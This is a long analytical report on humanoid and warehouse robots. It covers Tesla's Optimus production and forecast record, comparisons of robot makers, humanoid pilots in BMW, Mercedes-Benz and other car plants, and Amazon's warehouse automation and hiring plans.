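He also disagreed with people who argue from the success of language models that enough data will solve the problem. He argued that machine learning's great successes with speech, pictures and text all relied on decades of earlier work on recording and representing those signals. Engineers could compress speech for telephone lines, for example, long before neural networks could transcribe it. Nobody has a comparable standard for recording touch, so a company can't just buy more touch data. Teleoperation doesn't supply that data either, since most operators can't feel what the robot's hand is touching and learn to work by eye.

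Google DeepMind's results from July 2026 partially test Brooks's view. If he is right, a robot should do well when a camera shows everything that matters and badly when the outcome depends on touch. The results for the Sharpa hands fit this prediction. The hands did far better at unscrewing a light bulb than at screwing one in, and they struggled to seal a ziplock bag. A person can feel at once whether the two halves of the seal have engaged, but this is hard to see on camera.

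Other results count against the strongest claims for touch sensing. DeepMind's two-finger grippers did well at precise insertion, and Nvidia's GR00T 2 plugged in network cables almost every time without any touch input. In both cases the gripper or the connector does much of what fingertips would otherwise do. Touch probably matters most when the object shifts inside the hand.

The touch sensors in the Sharpa hand's fingertips complicate the test, because the weak results would fit Brooks's argument whether or not the model used them. He thinks robots lack good touch data, not only touch sensors. A better test would train the same hand on the same tasks for the same number of hours, with and without the touch signal. The gains DeepMind later reported for version 2.5 also make "won't learn" look too strong.

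Robot makers seem to accept much of his diagnosis. Figure says the fingertips of Figure 03 can detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a small coin, and Microsoft built touch into its Rho-alpha model.

### Tesla starts production

Tesla announced in its third-quarter shareholder update, on 21 October 2026, that it had begun building Optimus on high-volume lines at its factory in Fremont, California. Its previous quarterly update had promised this for later in the year, after workers removed the Model S and Model X lines. *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, an article on the Tesla enthusiast website Teslarati, quotes the company as calling the new machines "the first production-quality bots that we have manufactured". The phrase means that Tesla made them with the process it intends to use for a commercial product, and doesn't describe what the robots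 can do.

Tesla didn't disclose in the update how many robots it has made, and it gave no price or figures for orders or robot revenue. Its table of factories lists Fremont as in "early ramp" and Texas as under construction (Infobae, 2026), and the capacity entry for Optimus is blank (易).

Tesla's production targets, by contrast, are very high. The Fremont line is designed to make one million robots a year, and Musk said most of the equipment for it was already in place. In Texas, Tesla plans to make 10 million a year of a later version, Optimus 4. According to the transcript summary in StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), that factory would make more of its own parts, including some circuit boards. The summary also includes a warning that production at this scale would be extremely hard.

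ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the date for reaching 20,000 robots a week. Musk was less definite on the call, saying it would take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2026). The target equals 1.04 million robots a year, which would require the whole Fremont line to run at its design capacity. Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the third quarter, about 37,000 a week, so at the target rate it would make more than half as many robots as cars.

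Musk expects a slow start. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Tesla can build robots only as fast as it can get the scarcest one. If each degree of freedom in the hands had its own motor, a robot with 22 per hand would need 44 motors, and building 20,000 robots a week would take 880,000. Musk has said repeatedly that no supply chain existed for such parts. Teslarati reports that in September Tesla approved three companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce components. All three are Chinese, so a good deal of the labour that goes into Optimus will initially be on another continent.

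Tesla expects to deliver the first robots to other companies around the end of 2027, for dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs. cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026), a Swiss news agency report, adds that parts of the design are still changing and that Musk wants to sell to households later. 易 reports that he told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. If Tesla reached 20,000 a week by then, it would have to use most of the robots itself or store them until it found buyers.

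### Optimus Academy

Tesla improves its driver-assistance software with recordings from millions of customers' cars, but it has no similar supply of data for robots. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, said in July that Optimus would learn from watching factory workers, from demonstrations that dedicated teams record, from internet videos of people, and from its own practice in simulation and on real hardware. Musk wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots for the Optimus Academy, where the practice will take place.

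No other robot developer has described real-world practice on this scale. If 10,000 robots practised for ten hours a day, they would record 100,000 hours daily, more than four times the 23,500 hours of teleoperation behind GR00T 2. An hour of practice is usually less useful for training than an hour of skilled demonstration, because many of the attempts fail. Tesla hasn't explained who will put the objects back after each attempt when 10,000 robots are practising.

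The bigger difficulty is that Tesla needs thousands of robots to train the model, and those robots need hands that survive constant practice, but Tesla hasn't finished the hand. At full speed, the Fremont line would supply the Academy in a week or less. At the start of the ramp, it could take most of 2027, and any robots Tesla builds before it settles the hand's design will produce data for a hand it may replace. Infobae reports that the first robots will go to the Academy before Tesla puts them to work in its own factories.

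Musk promised a new video within one or two months that would show Optimus doing tasks without pre-programmed movements. In July, according to a transcript from AllMind AI, he had dismissed rivals' demonstrations as pre-programmed or remote-controlled and claimed that "there is no humanoid robot that is actually able to do generalized tasks". He is right that nobody has shown a humanoid that reliably does whatever work comes up, but DeepMind has published success rates for robots acting on their own. Tesla has not published comparable figures for Optimus.

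### How much Tesla is spending

Tesla's latest forecast for its 2026 capital spending is about $20 billion, more than double the roughly $8.5 billion it spent in 2025. Press reports give different figures because the company changed its forecast twice. In January it expected to spend more than $20 billion, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026), and in the spring it raised this to more than $25 billion. On the October call its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, cut the forecast to "approximately $20 billion", and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*, found "over $20B" in the quarterly filing. Infobae's report on the results still used $25 billion.

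Taneja attributed the cut to efficient use of capital. Dave Mazza of Roundhill Investments told Bloomberg that it looked more like "the ramp slipping", according to Business Standard's *Tesla cuts capex plan to $20 billion, raising doubts over AI ambitions* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (2026) also links the cut to lower-than-expected investment in AI and robotics. But the cut is only weak evidence about Optimus, because the total also covers robotaxis, data centres, solar equipment and a chip factory, and Tesla didn't say which projects it had slowed.

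### Tesla's record of forecasts

Investors have reason to be careful with Musk's dates. When he first presented Optimus in 2021, a dancer in a costume stood in for the robot. Longport (2025) reports that Tesla planned in early 2025 to build 5,000 robots that year and 50,000 in 2026, but that Musk gave up the first target, mainly because of the robot's hand.

| Date of forecast | What Musk or Tesla forecast | What happened |
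|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed one in autumn 2022 |
| April 2022 | Production of a first version, he hoped, in 2023 | Production began in 2026 |
| April 2024 | Useful work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024; sales to others by the end of 2025 | In January 2026 Musk said the robots were not yet doing significant factory work; Tesla had sold none to outside customers |
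| January 2025 | Several thousand robots in 2025; deliveries to other companies from the second half of 2026 | Tesla missed the first target; it now expects outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |
| March 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | Tesla reportedly dropped the 2025 target; it started the Fremont line in autumn 2026 and gave no count |
| October 2025 | Start of a production line by the end of 2026 | Tesla met this target |
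| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week after at least a year; outside deliveries around the end of 2027 | Still open |

To build 50,000 robots in 2026, Tesla would have had to make about 5,000 a week from the October announcement to the end of the year. In April 2024 Musk said deliveries outside the company were about 20 months away. In October 2026, thirty months later, he said they were still about 14 months away.

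Tesla met its targets for showing a prototype and starting a production line, but missed those that required robots to do useful work or leave the factory in large numbers. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that knows how to set up factories but still has to solve the hand and the software. A full production line in 2028 therefore seems more believable than a useful general worker by then. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, adds durability to the unsolved problems and argues that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same hurdles.

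### How the other makers compare

The figures below come from the makers, who test payload and running time in their own ways, so small differences mean little. The measurements for Apollo 2 are the ones Apptronik gave for the first Apollo.

| Robot | Height and weight | Payload | Hands | Running time | Stage of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | 1.73 m, 61 kg | 20 kg | Five fingers, touch sensors, palm camera | About 5 hours | In production at Figure's own factory; first line has a design capacity of 12,000 a year |
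| Boston Dynamics Atlas | 1.9 m, 90 kg | 30 kg sustained, 50 kg briefly | Human-sized, with touch sensors | About 4 hours; swaps its own battery | Production from January 2026, with that year's output promised to Hyundai and Google DeepMind |
| Apptronik Apollo 2 | 1.73 m, 73 kg | 25 kg | Inspire or Sharpa five-fingered hands in Google's tests | About 4 hours per battery | Trials with customers such as Mercedes-Benz |
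| Agility Robotics Digit | 1.75 m, 65 kg | 16 kg | Simple grippers for boxes and bins | Up to 4 hours | In paid warehouse work since 2024 |
| 1X NEO | 1.68 m, 30 kg | 25 kg carried | 22 degrees of freedom | About 4 hours | Orders from households since October 2025, with deliveries planned from 2026 |
| Unitree G1 | 1.32 m, 35 kg | 2 to 3 kg per arm | Optional, three fingers | About 2 hours | Series production, largely for research and education |
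| XPeng IRON | 1.78 m, 70 kg | Not stated | 22 degrees of freedom | Not stated | Series production planned for the end of 2026 |

The robots in longest commercial use have the simplest hands. Digit carries plastic bins, which a pair of grippers can hold by the sides, and customers can buy a G1 with no working fingers. The two robots with 22-degree-of-freedom hands, NEO and IRON, had only reached first orders or planned production when their makers announced these figures. This is partly because Digit is an older design, but it also suggests that companies can sell a humanoid fairly soon if they choose work that doesn't need fingers. Replacing a failed server board requires fingers or a gripper made for that board.

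The machines also differ in weight. An industrial arm usually stops safely when somebody cuts its power, but a humanoid on two legs falls over. Brooks pointed out in the same essay that a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much and so releases far more energy when it falls. He advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. The 30-kilogram NEO, which 1X covers in soft material and drives with tendons, therefore makes sense for a home, while the 90-kilogram Atlas can lift heavy car parts but needs more room around it. Brooks expects that within 15 years most machines sold as humanoids will have wheels, and many will have grippers instead of human-like hands.

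## Humanoid robots at work in car plants

Carmakers were among the first companies to give humanoid robots factory work, and their trials are the best evidence so far of how the robots perform on a production line. The longest trial, at a BMW plant in South Carolina, lasted most of a year and covered a single task. Google DeepMind has published a success rate for a different task at two Mercedes-Benz plants. Hyundai, Renault, Toyota and Honda have mostly announced plans or early tests.

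### Why companies with thousands of robots want humanoids

Carmakers have used fixed robot arms for decades, mainly to weld body frames or spread adhesive on door panels. Renault runs 11,000 conventional industrial robots, according to the Czech news site Volný. Potter points out in *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers* that fixed arms are still better at steady, repetitive work than robots on legs or wheels.

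The car plant jobs not yet automated are awkward for conventional robots. Most plants have aisles, shelves and handles designed for people, and Volný reports that rebuilding a plant for conventional automation often costs more than the robot. A humanoid could in theory walk up to the shelf a person uses now.

Many of these jobs also change from one car to the next, because a line builds different versions of a car in succession and each version needs its own brackets and trims. Before assembly, somebody has to gather the right parts for each car, a job known as kitting, which carmakers often call sequencing. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* explains that fixed movements don't work here because the carts and boxes never stop in quite the same place, and the parts shift, turn or hide one another. Carmakers also have trouble keeping workers in such basic jobs, according to Vanguardia's *Robots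 humanoides*.

Ben Armstrong, who directs the Industrial Performance Center at MIT, doubts that this work requires humanoids. Vanguardia quotes him as calling them a million-dollar solution to a hundred-dollar problem, because simpler machines can often sort parts. He also thinks that car plants are already so automated that automating the rest may save little. Hyundai's plant near Savannah, Georgia, gives his view some support, because non-humanoid machines already do several jobs there. Self-driving carts have largely replaced forklift trucks, four-legged robots look for defects under car bodies, and flat wheeled robots lift finished electric cars and carry them to the test stations.

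Better AI also helps ordinary robot arms. Márta Enyedi, a sales manager at the robot-arm maker Teradyne Robotics, said that AI could let robots recognise and grip loose parts, which used to be too complex, according to Világgazdaság's *Már a kecskeméti Mercedes-gyárban is munkába álltak az ember alakú robotok* (2026). Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on a pair of fixed arms as well as on a humanoid. Figure AI says its latest job at BMW is infeasible for a fixed arm, partly because the robot has to pull a heavy cart as well as sort parts, but BMW already has wheeled robots that move parts around its plants. The case for a humanoid seems strongest where a plant has many small jobs in different places, none big enough to justify buying a separate machine. Repair work in a data centre seems to fit that description better than welding does.

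### BMW Spartanburg: one task for most of a year

BMW and the start-up Figure announced their agreement in January 2024. After a first trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the BMW Group said that no Figure robots remained there and that it had no definite timetable for bringing them back.

The robots returned, and in 2025 Figure 02, the start-up's second-generation humanoid, worked in the plant's body shop. It took sheet-metal parts from a container and put them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds the pieces while fixed arms weld them. The BMW Group reports that over ten months the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, and helped build more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the same totals but counts 11 months.

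The robot handled 90,000 parts for 30,000 cars, or only three of the hundreds of parts in each car body. Its 1,250 hours amount to 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks, so it can't have worked full shifts for all of the ten or 11 months. Figure AI also mentions six months of daily running, which is consistent with 25 weeks of full shifts.

The robot seems to have spent much of the remaining time on practice. A BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that it had worked only outside production hours until some time in March 2025. In February, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had claimed that a "fleet" of robots was already performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. When the work moved into production hours, it still involved one robot doing one task. BMW would not say whether the plant had several humanoids taking turns.

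Figure 02 moved an average of 72 parts an hour. It loaded three parts in each cycle, so it completed a cycle about every 150 seconds. Figure AI gives the required cycle time as 84 seconds, including 37 for loading. At that pace without a break, the robot would have loaded about 129 parts an hour, so its average was 56 per cent of the required pace. The robot could load parts only when the line was running and a fixture was free, and the 1,250 hours may include waiting, so the average doesn't prove that the robot was slow. Neither company has published the robot's actual cycle time.

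Figure AI also aimed to place all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles, with a tolerance of five millimetres, and to get through each shift without anyone pausing or resetting the robot. It doesn't report how close it came to either target. BMW says the trial showed "measurable added value" but hasn't published the measurement. The trial is therefore good evidence that a humanoid can last for 1,250 hours on a real line, but it shows little about how reliably the robot worked.

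BMW also made the job easier by putting the robot in the body shop, which it chose because so much of the work there was already automated and the staff had long experience of introducing new machines. Self-driving carts brought nearly all the material. Volný notes that people nearby moved between tasks and handled exceptions outside the robot's job. By contrast, someone who repairs a power line after a storm has to handle the exceptions on a site nobody has prepared.

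Figure 03, the successor, arrived at Spartanburg in June 2026 to do a harder job in Hall 52, where BMW assembles versions of the X3. Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that parts arrive unsorted in large containers and the robot sorts them into a trolley. An automatic train or a self-driving cart then takes them to the assembly workers in the right order. The robot must choose the part and the slot each time, and shift its feet and balance while it reaches. Figure AI describes this as a first demonstration. Neither company has published the number of robots, their speed, their error rate or the amount of human help.

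### The Mercedes-Benz pilot in Kecskemét and Sindelfingen

Mercedes-Benz first tested Apptronik's Apollo robot at its Berlin-Marienfelde site, intending to use it mainly to carry parts to the production line. According to Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz accelerates the transformation of its production network*, employees who knew the production work taught the robot through teleoperation and augmented reality, and the company then began working on making it autonomous. Mercedes-Benz also invested low tens of millions of euros in Apptronik.

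In 2026 the newer Apollo 2 did kitting on running production lines at Kecskemét and Sindelfingen, picking metal brackets out of boxes of loose parts. The robot could correct movements that didn't go to plan, according to Világgazdaság.

Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that the models improved a lot in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved into the factory, Infobae reports. At BMW's Spartanburg plant, movements that Figure 02 had learned in the laboratory also carried over to shift work faster than the company expected. Both companies have an interest in reporting success, but similar results with robots from two different makers suggest that moving a practised skill from the laboratory to the factory is easier than learning the skill.

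Google DeepMind has not published how many attempts the 96 per cent success rate is based on, how fast the work was or how often a person intervened. *Mercedes-Benz Aktie*, a German stock-market article, notes that the announcement included no quantities, costs or timetable for regular use.

The percentage is more reliable when the robot has made more attempts. If the robot succeeded 48 times out of 50, its true success rate could plausibly be from 86 to 99 per cent. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 95 to 97 per cent.

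The definition of an attempt matters even more. Suppose that a tray holds ten brackets and that errors are independent. If 96 per cent of brackets went in correctly, only about 66 per cent of trays would be free of errors, whereas a robot that completed 96 per cent of trays without error would have placed about 99.6 per cent of brackets correctly. The number of interventions could also matter, since a robot that gets help with every tenth bracket might still finish 96 per cent of them.

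The work at both plants is still a pilot, and Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes it as a proof of concept.

### What a 96 per cent success rate means over a shift

A factory robot repeats its task so often that even a small failure rate causes many failures. At Figure 02's average of 72 parts an hour, a robot would handle 576 parts in an eight-hour shift. It would fail about 23 times at a 96 per cent success rate, and less than once on average at 99.9 per cent. The pace comes from Figure 02 at BMW and the 96 per cent from Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz, and neither carmaker has published both figures for the same robot.

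The table also assumes that each failure takes a person two minutes to notice and fix, and that no two robots fail at once.

| Success rate per part | Failures in 576 parts | Human time per shift | Robots one person could look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 23 | 46 minutes | About 10 |
| 99% | 6 | 12 minutes | About 40 |
| 99.9% | Fewer than 1 | About 1 minute | About 400 |

At a 96 per cent success rate, ten robots need one person working full-time to correct their mistakes. To reach 99.9 per cent, developers must eliminate 39 of every 40 failures. Practice at the task can help a lot, as it did for Chen and colleagues' humanoid, but their 100 attempts per task are too few to distinguish a 99 per cent success rate from 99.9 per cent.

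*Mercedes-Benz Aktie* points out that each failure would hold up the line or force a person to redo the work. How serious that is depends on the job. A worker can prepare trays some time before the line needs them, so a missing bracket does little harm if somebody notices it in time. There is no such slack at a welding fixture. With an 84-second cycle, the line would lose more than one car in a two-minute stop, and about 33 cars in a shift with 23 such stops. This is probably one reason BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Hyundai have all chosen parts sorting for their humanoids.

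### Hexagon's AEON at BMW Leipzig and Volvo Ghent

Sources differ on which humanoid works at BMW's plant in Leipzig. Volný names Figure 02, but BMW Group pages name AEON, made by the Zurich-based robotics arm of Hexagon, a maker of sensors and software. AEON has a human-like upper body on wheels, and BMW can fit it with different hands, grippers or scanning tools. According to Dnistran's *Volvo Is Bringing Humanoid Robots Into Its Factories*, it is 1.65 metres tall, weighs 60 kilograms and can carry 10 kilograms. That is a third of what Atlas can carry for sustained work.

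BMW evaluates each robot in several stages before deciding whether to use it regularly. Its engineers first assess the robot on paper, then test it on real BMW tasks in the maker's laboratory, then try it briefly in a plant, and then start the pilot. AEON had its first short trial at Leipzig in December 2025. BMW planned another from April 2026 and the pilot from that summer, in the assembly of high-voltage batteries and the production of exterior parts.

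Hexagon Robotics announced in *New milestone with BMW Group* (12 June 2026) that AEON had begun "production tasks" at the plant while still in training. Hexagon also promised deployment in production by the end of 2026, so the June work evidently fell short of that. Battery assembly was still taking place in a separate area called the Innovation Garage. Particle.news' *BMW to Pilot Hexagon AEON Humanoid Robots at Leipzig Plant This Year*, a news summary, mentions two robots and a battery life of about three hours. BMW and Hexagon have not published the robots' speed, success rate or number of interventions.

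Volvo Cars began working with the AEON robot in November 2026 at its plant in Ghent, Belgium. Employees are using imitation learning to teach the robot to place parts precisely in two fixtures. It is due to move on to harder tasks, such as handling several parts, moving around the hall and working with the plant's other machines. Volvo plans a pilot with more robots in the first half of 2027 and production use from the middle of that year. Potter points out that nothing at Ghent counts as production yet. Volvo hasn't said how many robots it has there or how well they perform.

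### Plans at Hyundai, Renault, Toyota and Honda

Hyundai, which bought Boston Dynamics in 2021, is the carmaker most committed to robots. Volný reports that Hyundai ran a pilot with the Atlas humanoid in October 2025 and wants to use Atlas regularly from 2028. Its first job will be to sort components into the order in which workers install them. Hyundai also announced at CES, a technology fair, that it would have capacity to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. This is a design capacity, so it is weak evidence of how many robots Hyundai's own plants will use.

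Hyundai employees in South Korea went on strike in the summer of 2026 to demand a say in how the company uses robots. Brent Stubbs, an executive at the Georgia plant, expects robots to create better jobs, and Hyundai has set up an apprenticeship there in robot maintenance.

Renault has bought a stake in Wandercraft, which makes the Calvin humanoid. According to Volný, Renault wants ten Calvins at work by the end of 2026 and 350 in its French and Spanish plants a year later. That is a very ambitious increase, though 350 humanoids would equal only about 3 per cent of the company's conventional robots. Renault has said that human dexterity and quick decisions remain irreplaceable.

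Toyota and Honda are trying out humanoids in Japanese factories on jobs ranging from fitting wire harnesses to final inspection, according to an Automotive News report quoted in Jalopnik's *Honda And Toyota Want A Robotic Future* (2026). A wire harness, the bundle of cables that connects a car's electrical parts, sags and twists as a worker threads it through the body and pushes in the connectors, so fitting one is much harder than placing a bracket on a tray. The Jalopnik article asks whether two-legged robots have the dexterity for this, and Toyota and Honda have not published results that would answer the question.

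Final inspection depends on judgment, which Ford's experience suggests is hard to replace. Vanguardia reports that the company used an AI system to try to improve the quality of its cars, but the system made mistakes and Ford ended up hiring 350 experienced engineers, some of them Ford retirees. This supports Lee's view that expertise is often scarcer than manual labour.

Honda also wants to design future cars for assembly in plants staffed by humanoids. This partly weakens the original reason for the human shape, which was that the robot could work in an unmodified factory. If Honda redesigns its cars to suit the robot, a simpler robot may be enough.

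| Plant and robot | Task | Robots | Duration or date | Speed | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW Spartanburg, Figure 02 | Loading sheet metal for welding | One at a time; total undisclosed | 10 to 11 months, 1,250 hours | 72 parts an hour on average | Undisclosed; the target was none |
| BMW Spartanburg, Figure 03 | Sorting parts into trolleys | Undisclosed | Since June 2026 | Undisclosed; slower than people | Undisclosed |
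| BMW Leipzig, AEON | Battery assembly and exterior parts | Two, according to Particle.news | First test in December 2025; pilot planned from summer 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Volvo Ghent, AEON | Placing parts in two fixtures | Undisclosed | In training since November 2026 | Undisclosed | Staff train the robots; otherwise undisclosed |
| Mercedes-Benz Kecskemét and Sindelfingen, Apollo 2 | Kitting metal brackets | Undisclosed | Results in November 2026; length undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
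| Hyundai, Atlas | Sorting parts into order | Undisclosed | Regular use planned from 2028 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Renault, Calvin | Undisclosed for the planned fleet | 10 planned by the end of 2026, 350 a year later | Planned | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Toyota and Honda, Japanese plants | Wire harnesses to final inspection | Undisclosed | Trials by October 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

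### Still slower than people, but improving

In June 2026 BMW invited reporters to watch Figure 03 at Spartanburg. The robot left its charging station, took a part from a stack of plastic boxes, put it on a cart and pulled the cart across the floor. Its movements were slow and stiff, according to Vanguardia. Ulrich Wieland, who runs the plant's logistics, told the reporters that humanoids "are still slower than humans" but are advancing fast.

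The first part of his remark is easy to believe, since the reporters could see it and BMW had no reason to play down its own project. The second part is harder to check because neither BMW nor Figure has published the robot's speed at two different dates, but some indirect evidence supports it. About a year after Figure 02 began production work with a few known parts, Figure 03 was sorting randomly placed parts. Google DeepMind also reports speed gains for Gemini Robotics 2.5.

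If a robot works at half a person's speed and each new version cuts the time per task by a quarter, the third new version will be faster than the person. A robot that starts at a fifth of a person's speed needs six new versions. This assumes equal gains each time, which is optimistic because developers usually find the easy savings first.

Factories adopt robots more slowly than developers improve them. Between the agreement in January 2024 and the demonstration in June 2026, the Spartanburg plant completed one production task and started a second. A faster control model won't shorten every stage of adoption, because a carmaker also has to check safety, connect the robot to its other machines and monitor its reliability over months of shifts.

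A slow robot is good enough for some jobs. One that prepares trays can make up for being slow by working longer hours, as Epoch AI argues, provided that the plant has room to store the trays. Longer hours don't help on a welding line, because the robot has to keep up with the other machines. Repair jobs vary in the same way. A robot could take all night to replace a failed server if other machines had taken over the server's work, but a burst coolant pipe would need fixing promptly.

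## Amazon's warehouse robots and its plans to hire fewer people

Amazon has more than a million robots at work, and Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that no other organisation has as many. Most are low wheeled platforms that carry shelves. Huxiu reports that Scott Dresser, who heads Amazon Robotics, told Ars Technica in October 2026 that only a few thousand are arms that can grip a product or a parcel. If that means fewer than 10,000, arms make up less than 1 per cent of the fleet. Amazon has automated much of the carrying in its warehouses, but people still do most of the work that needs hands.

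### Putting an item into storage

New items reach the warehouse floor in plastic totes and have to be put into pods, which are fabric bookcases about 2.5 metres tall with small bins on each side and elastic bands across the front to keep things from falling out. People do this by hand more than 14 billion times a year, according to *Stow*, a paper by Amazon engineers (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a machine that takes over part of the job, one of two versions of Vulcan, Amazon's first robot with a sense of touch.

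One person checks the incoming items for damage, sets aside those the robot can't handle, such as liquids, and feeds the rest to three machines. Each machine holds 32 items in a rack so that it can choose one that fits the available space. Cameras view the contents through the bin's elastic bands, and software estimates how much room the arm could make by pushing them aside. One device then turns the item to the correct angle and another hooks the bands open. The main arm grips the item between two paddles fitted with small conveyor belts, slides a thin aluminium plank into the bin to push other things over, and runs the belts to feed the item in. Force sensors detect when the plank meets a wall or something jams.

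Amazon's robots succeeded in 85.9 per cent of 100,000 attempts to stow items at a working warehouse. In another 9.3 per cent, the item stayed in the gripper and the robot could try again later, so the only loss was time. The remaining 4.8 per cent were defects, mostly items that fell on the floor. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At those rates, a robot makes about 260 attempts an hour and drops roughly ten items that someone has to pick up.

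The robots still save a lot of labour. A person feeding three machines stores about 670 items an hour, nearly three times as many as a person working by hand, though this doesn't count the staff who retrieve dropped items and repair the machines. Vulcan mostly fills the highest and lowest bins, which people can reach only by using a step ladder or crouching. Hudson and colleagues estimated that if robots filled just the top rows, the people filling the other rows would work 4.5 per cent faster.

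### Fetching it for a customer

The robots that move the pods were developed from those of Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought for $775 million in 2012. A current model, Hercules, drives under a pod, lifts it and carries it across a floor marked with a grid. Huxiu reports that Hercules can lift about 567 kilograms and has half as many parts as its predecessor, which makes it easier to build and maintain. Software called DeepFleet coordinates the robots' movements, and Amazon claims that it cut their travel time by 10 per cent, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. Amazon also scatters its stock almost at random among the pods, so that two stations seldom need the same pod at once.

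When a customer orders an item, a robot brings the pod holding it to a station, where an employee picks it out. This removed miles of walking from the job without requiring a robot that could handle a million different products.

The second version of Vulcan uses a camera and a suction cup to do some of the picking. Amazon says it can handle about three quarters of the products on offer, and a person takes over when it can't. Its record in a real warehouse was weaker. Between January and March 2025, Amazon's software assigned it 6,561 requests that had already passed a filter for suitability. The robot tried to extract the item in 5,157 cases and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9 per cent of its attempts and 71.5 per cent of the requests. In most of the other cases, it failed to open the bands or find a safe way to grip the item, and stopped before trying to extract it. Each time that happened,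 a mobile robot had to take the whole pod to a person, which added traffic to the floor. These figures come from an early deployment, so the robot may have improved. Amazon runs it in Spokane, Washington, and in Hamburg, and plans wider use in 2027.

In Sequoia, a storage system that Amazon introduced in Houston in 2023, mobile robots and a gantry bring employees containers instead of pods, at a height between mid-thigh and chest. After an employee takes out the ordered items, a robotic arm called Sparrow consolidates the leftover stock so that only full containers go back into storage.

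### From parcel to truck

Employees pack many orders by hand, though Amazon also has machines that make a package to fit each order. Finished parcels then come down a conveyor belt in a heap. A robotic arm called Robin lifts them out one at a time with eight suction cups and puts each on a small mobile robot.

Choosing which parcel to lift is hard because the highest one may have only a corner sticking out of the pile. Amazon's engineers first wrote rules based on size and height, then later trained a model on records of earlier picks to predict which grip would work. In a test with about 1.16 million picks for each method, the model raised the success rate from 92.28 to 93.73 per cent, cutting failures by nearly a fifth. For two billion parcels, roughly the number Robin had handled by then, that would mean about 29 million fewer failed picks.

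Another arm, Cardinal, stacks parcels weighing up to about 23 kilograms into wheeled carts. Proteus, a mobile robot, moves the carts across the dock towards the trucks. It detects people and steers around them, while many pod-carrying robots stay in areas closed to staff. CP24's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports that Proteus works only in dock areas, at 25 US sites, and that a version able to cross a whole warehouse is due in Europe in the first half of 2027. Employees will give the new version a job, and it will work out the route and timing. Amazon also plans to expand its use of STARK, a robot that lifts full totes from conveyors onto carts, from Barcelona to 15 European sites by 2027, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*.

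### The plan to avoid 600,000 hires

*Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* (Picciano) reproduces an October 2025 New York Times article about Amazon's internal strategy documents. Amazon's automation team expected that the company could avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need in the United States by 2027, and more than 600,000 by 2033. The 2033 figure equals about half of Amazon's US workforce of nearly 1.2 million. Robotics and Automation News (2025) adds that the robotics division wanted to automate about 75 per cent of operations by around 2033 and expected to save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027, or about 30 cents an item.

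The two savings figures are consistent, since saving 30 cents an item would add up to $12.6 billion over 42 billion items, or 14 billion a year for three years, which is about the number that people stow by hand. The 75 per cent target is different from Amazon's claim that robots already help with three quarters of its deliveries, which counts an order if a robot helped in any way, even if a person picked and packed it.

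Amazon replied that the documents had been taken out of context and showed one team's thinking, not the company's hiring plan. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Explores Robotics Path That May Sideline 600,000 Jobs* also describes the figures as one team's internal modelling. This caution is fair because a robotics team has reason to be optimistic about its own machines, but it isn't a denial that the team expected these numbers. Business Insider obtained a separate internal memo that called Amazon's new robots, including Vulcan, "critical to flattening Amazon's hiring curve".

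The same documents led to headlines about both replacing jobs and avoiding hires, which are different things. Suppose Amazon's US business grew enough by 2033 to need 1.8 million workers with today's methods. If robots did the work of 600,000 of them, the workforce would stay at about 1.2 million and nobody would have to lose a job. If the business didn't grow at all, the same robots would leave work for only 600,000 people.

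Even then, Amazon might not need to dismiss anyone, because it could stop replacing people who leave. If a tenth of employees left each year, for example, the workforce would halve in about seven years. Current employees would notice little change, but people looking for warehouse work would find far fewer openings.

Amazon's layoffs have mostly been in its offices. It cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and in March it laid off at least 100 people in its robotics unit (Thubron, 2026, *Amazon's latest round of layoffs hits its robotics unit*).

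### What has happened since

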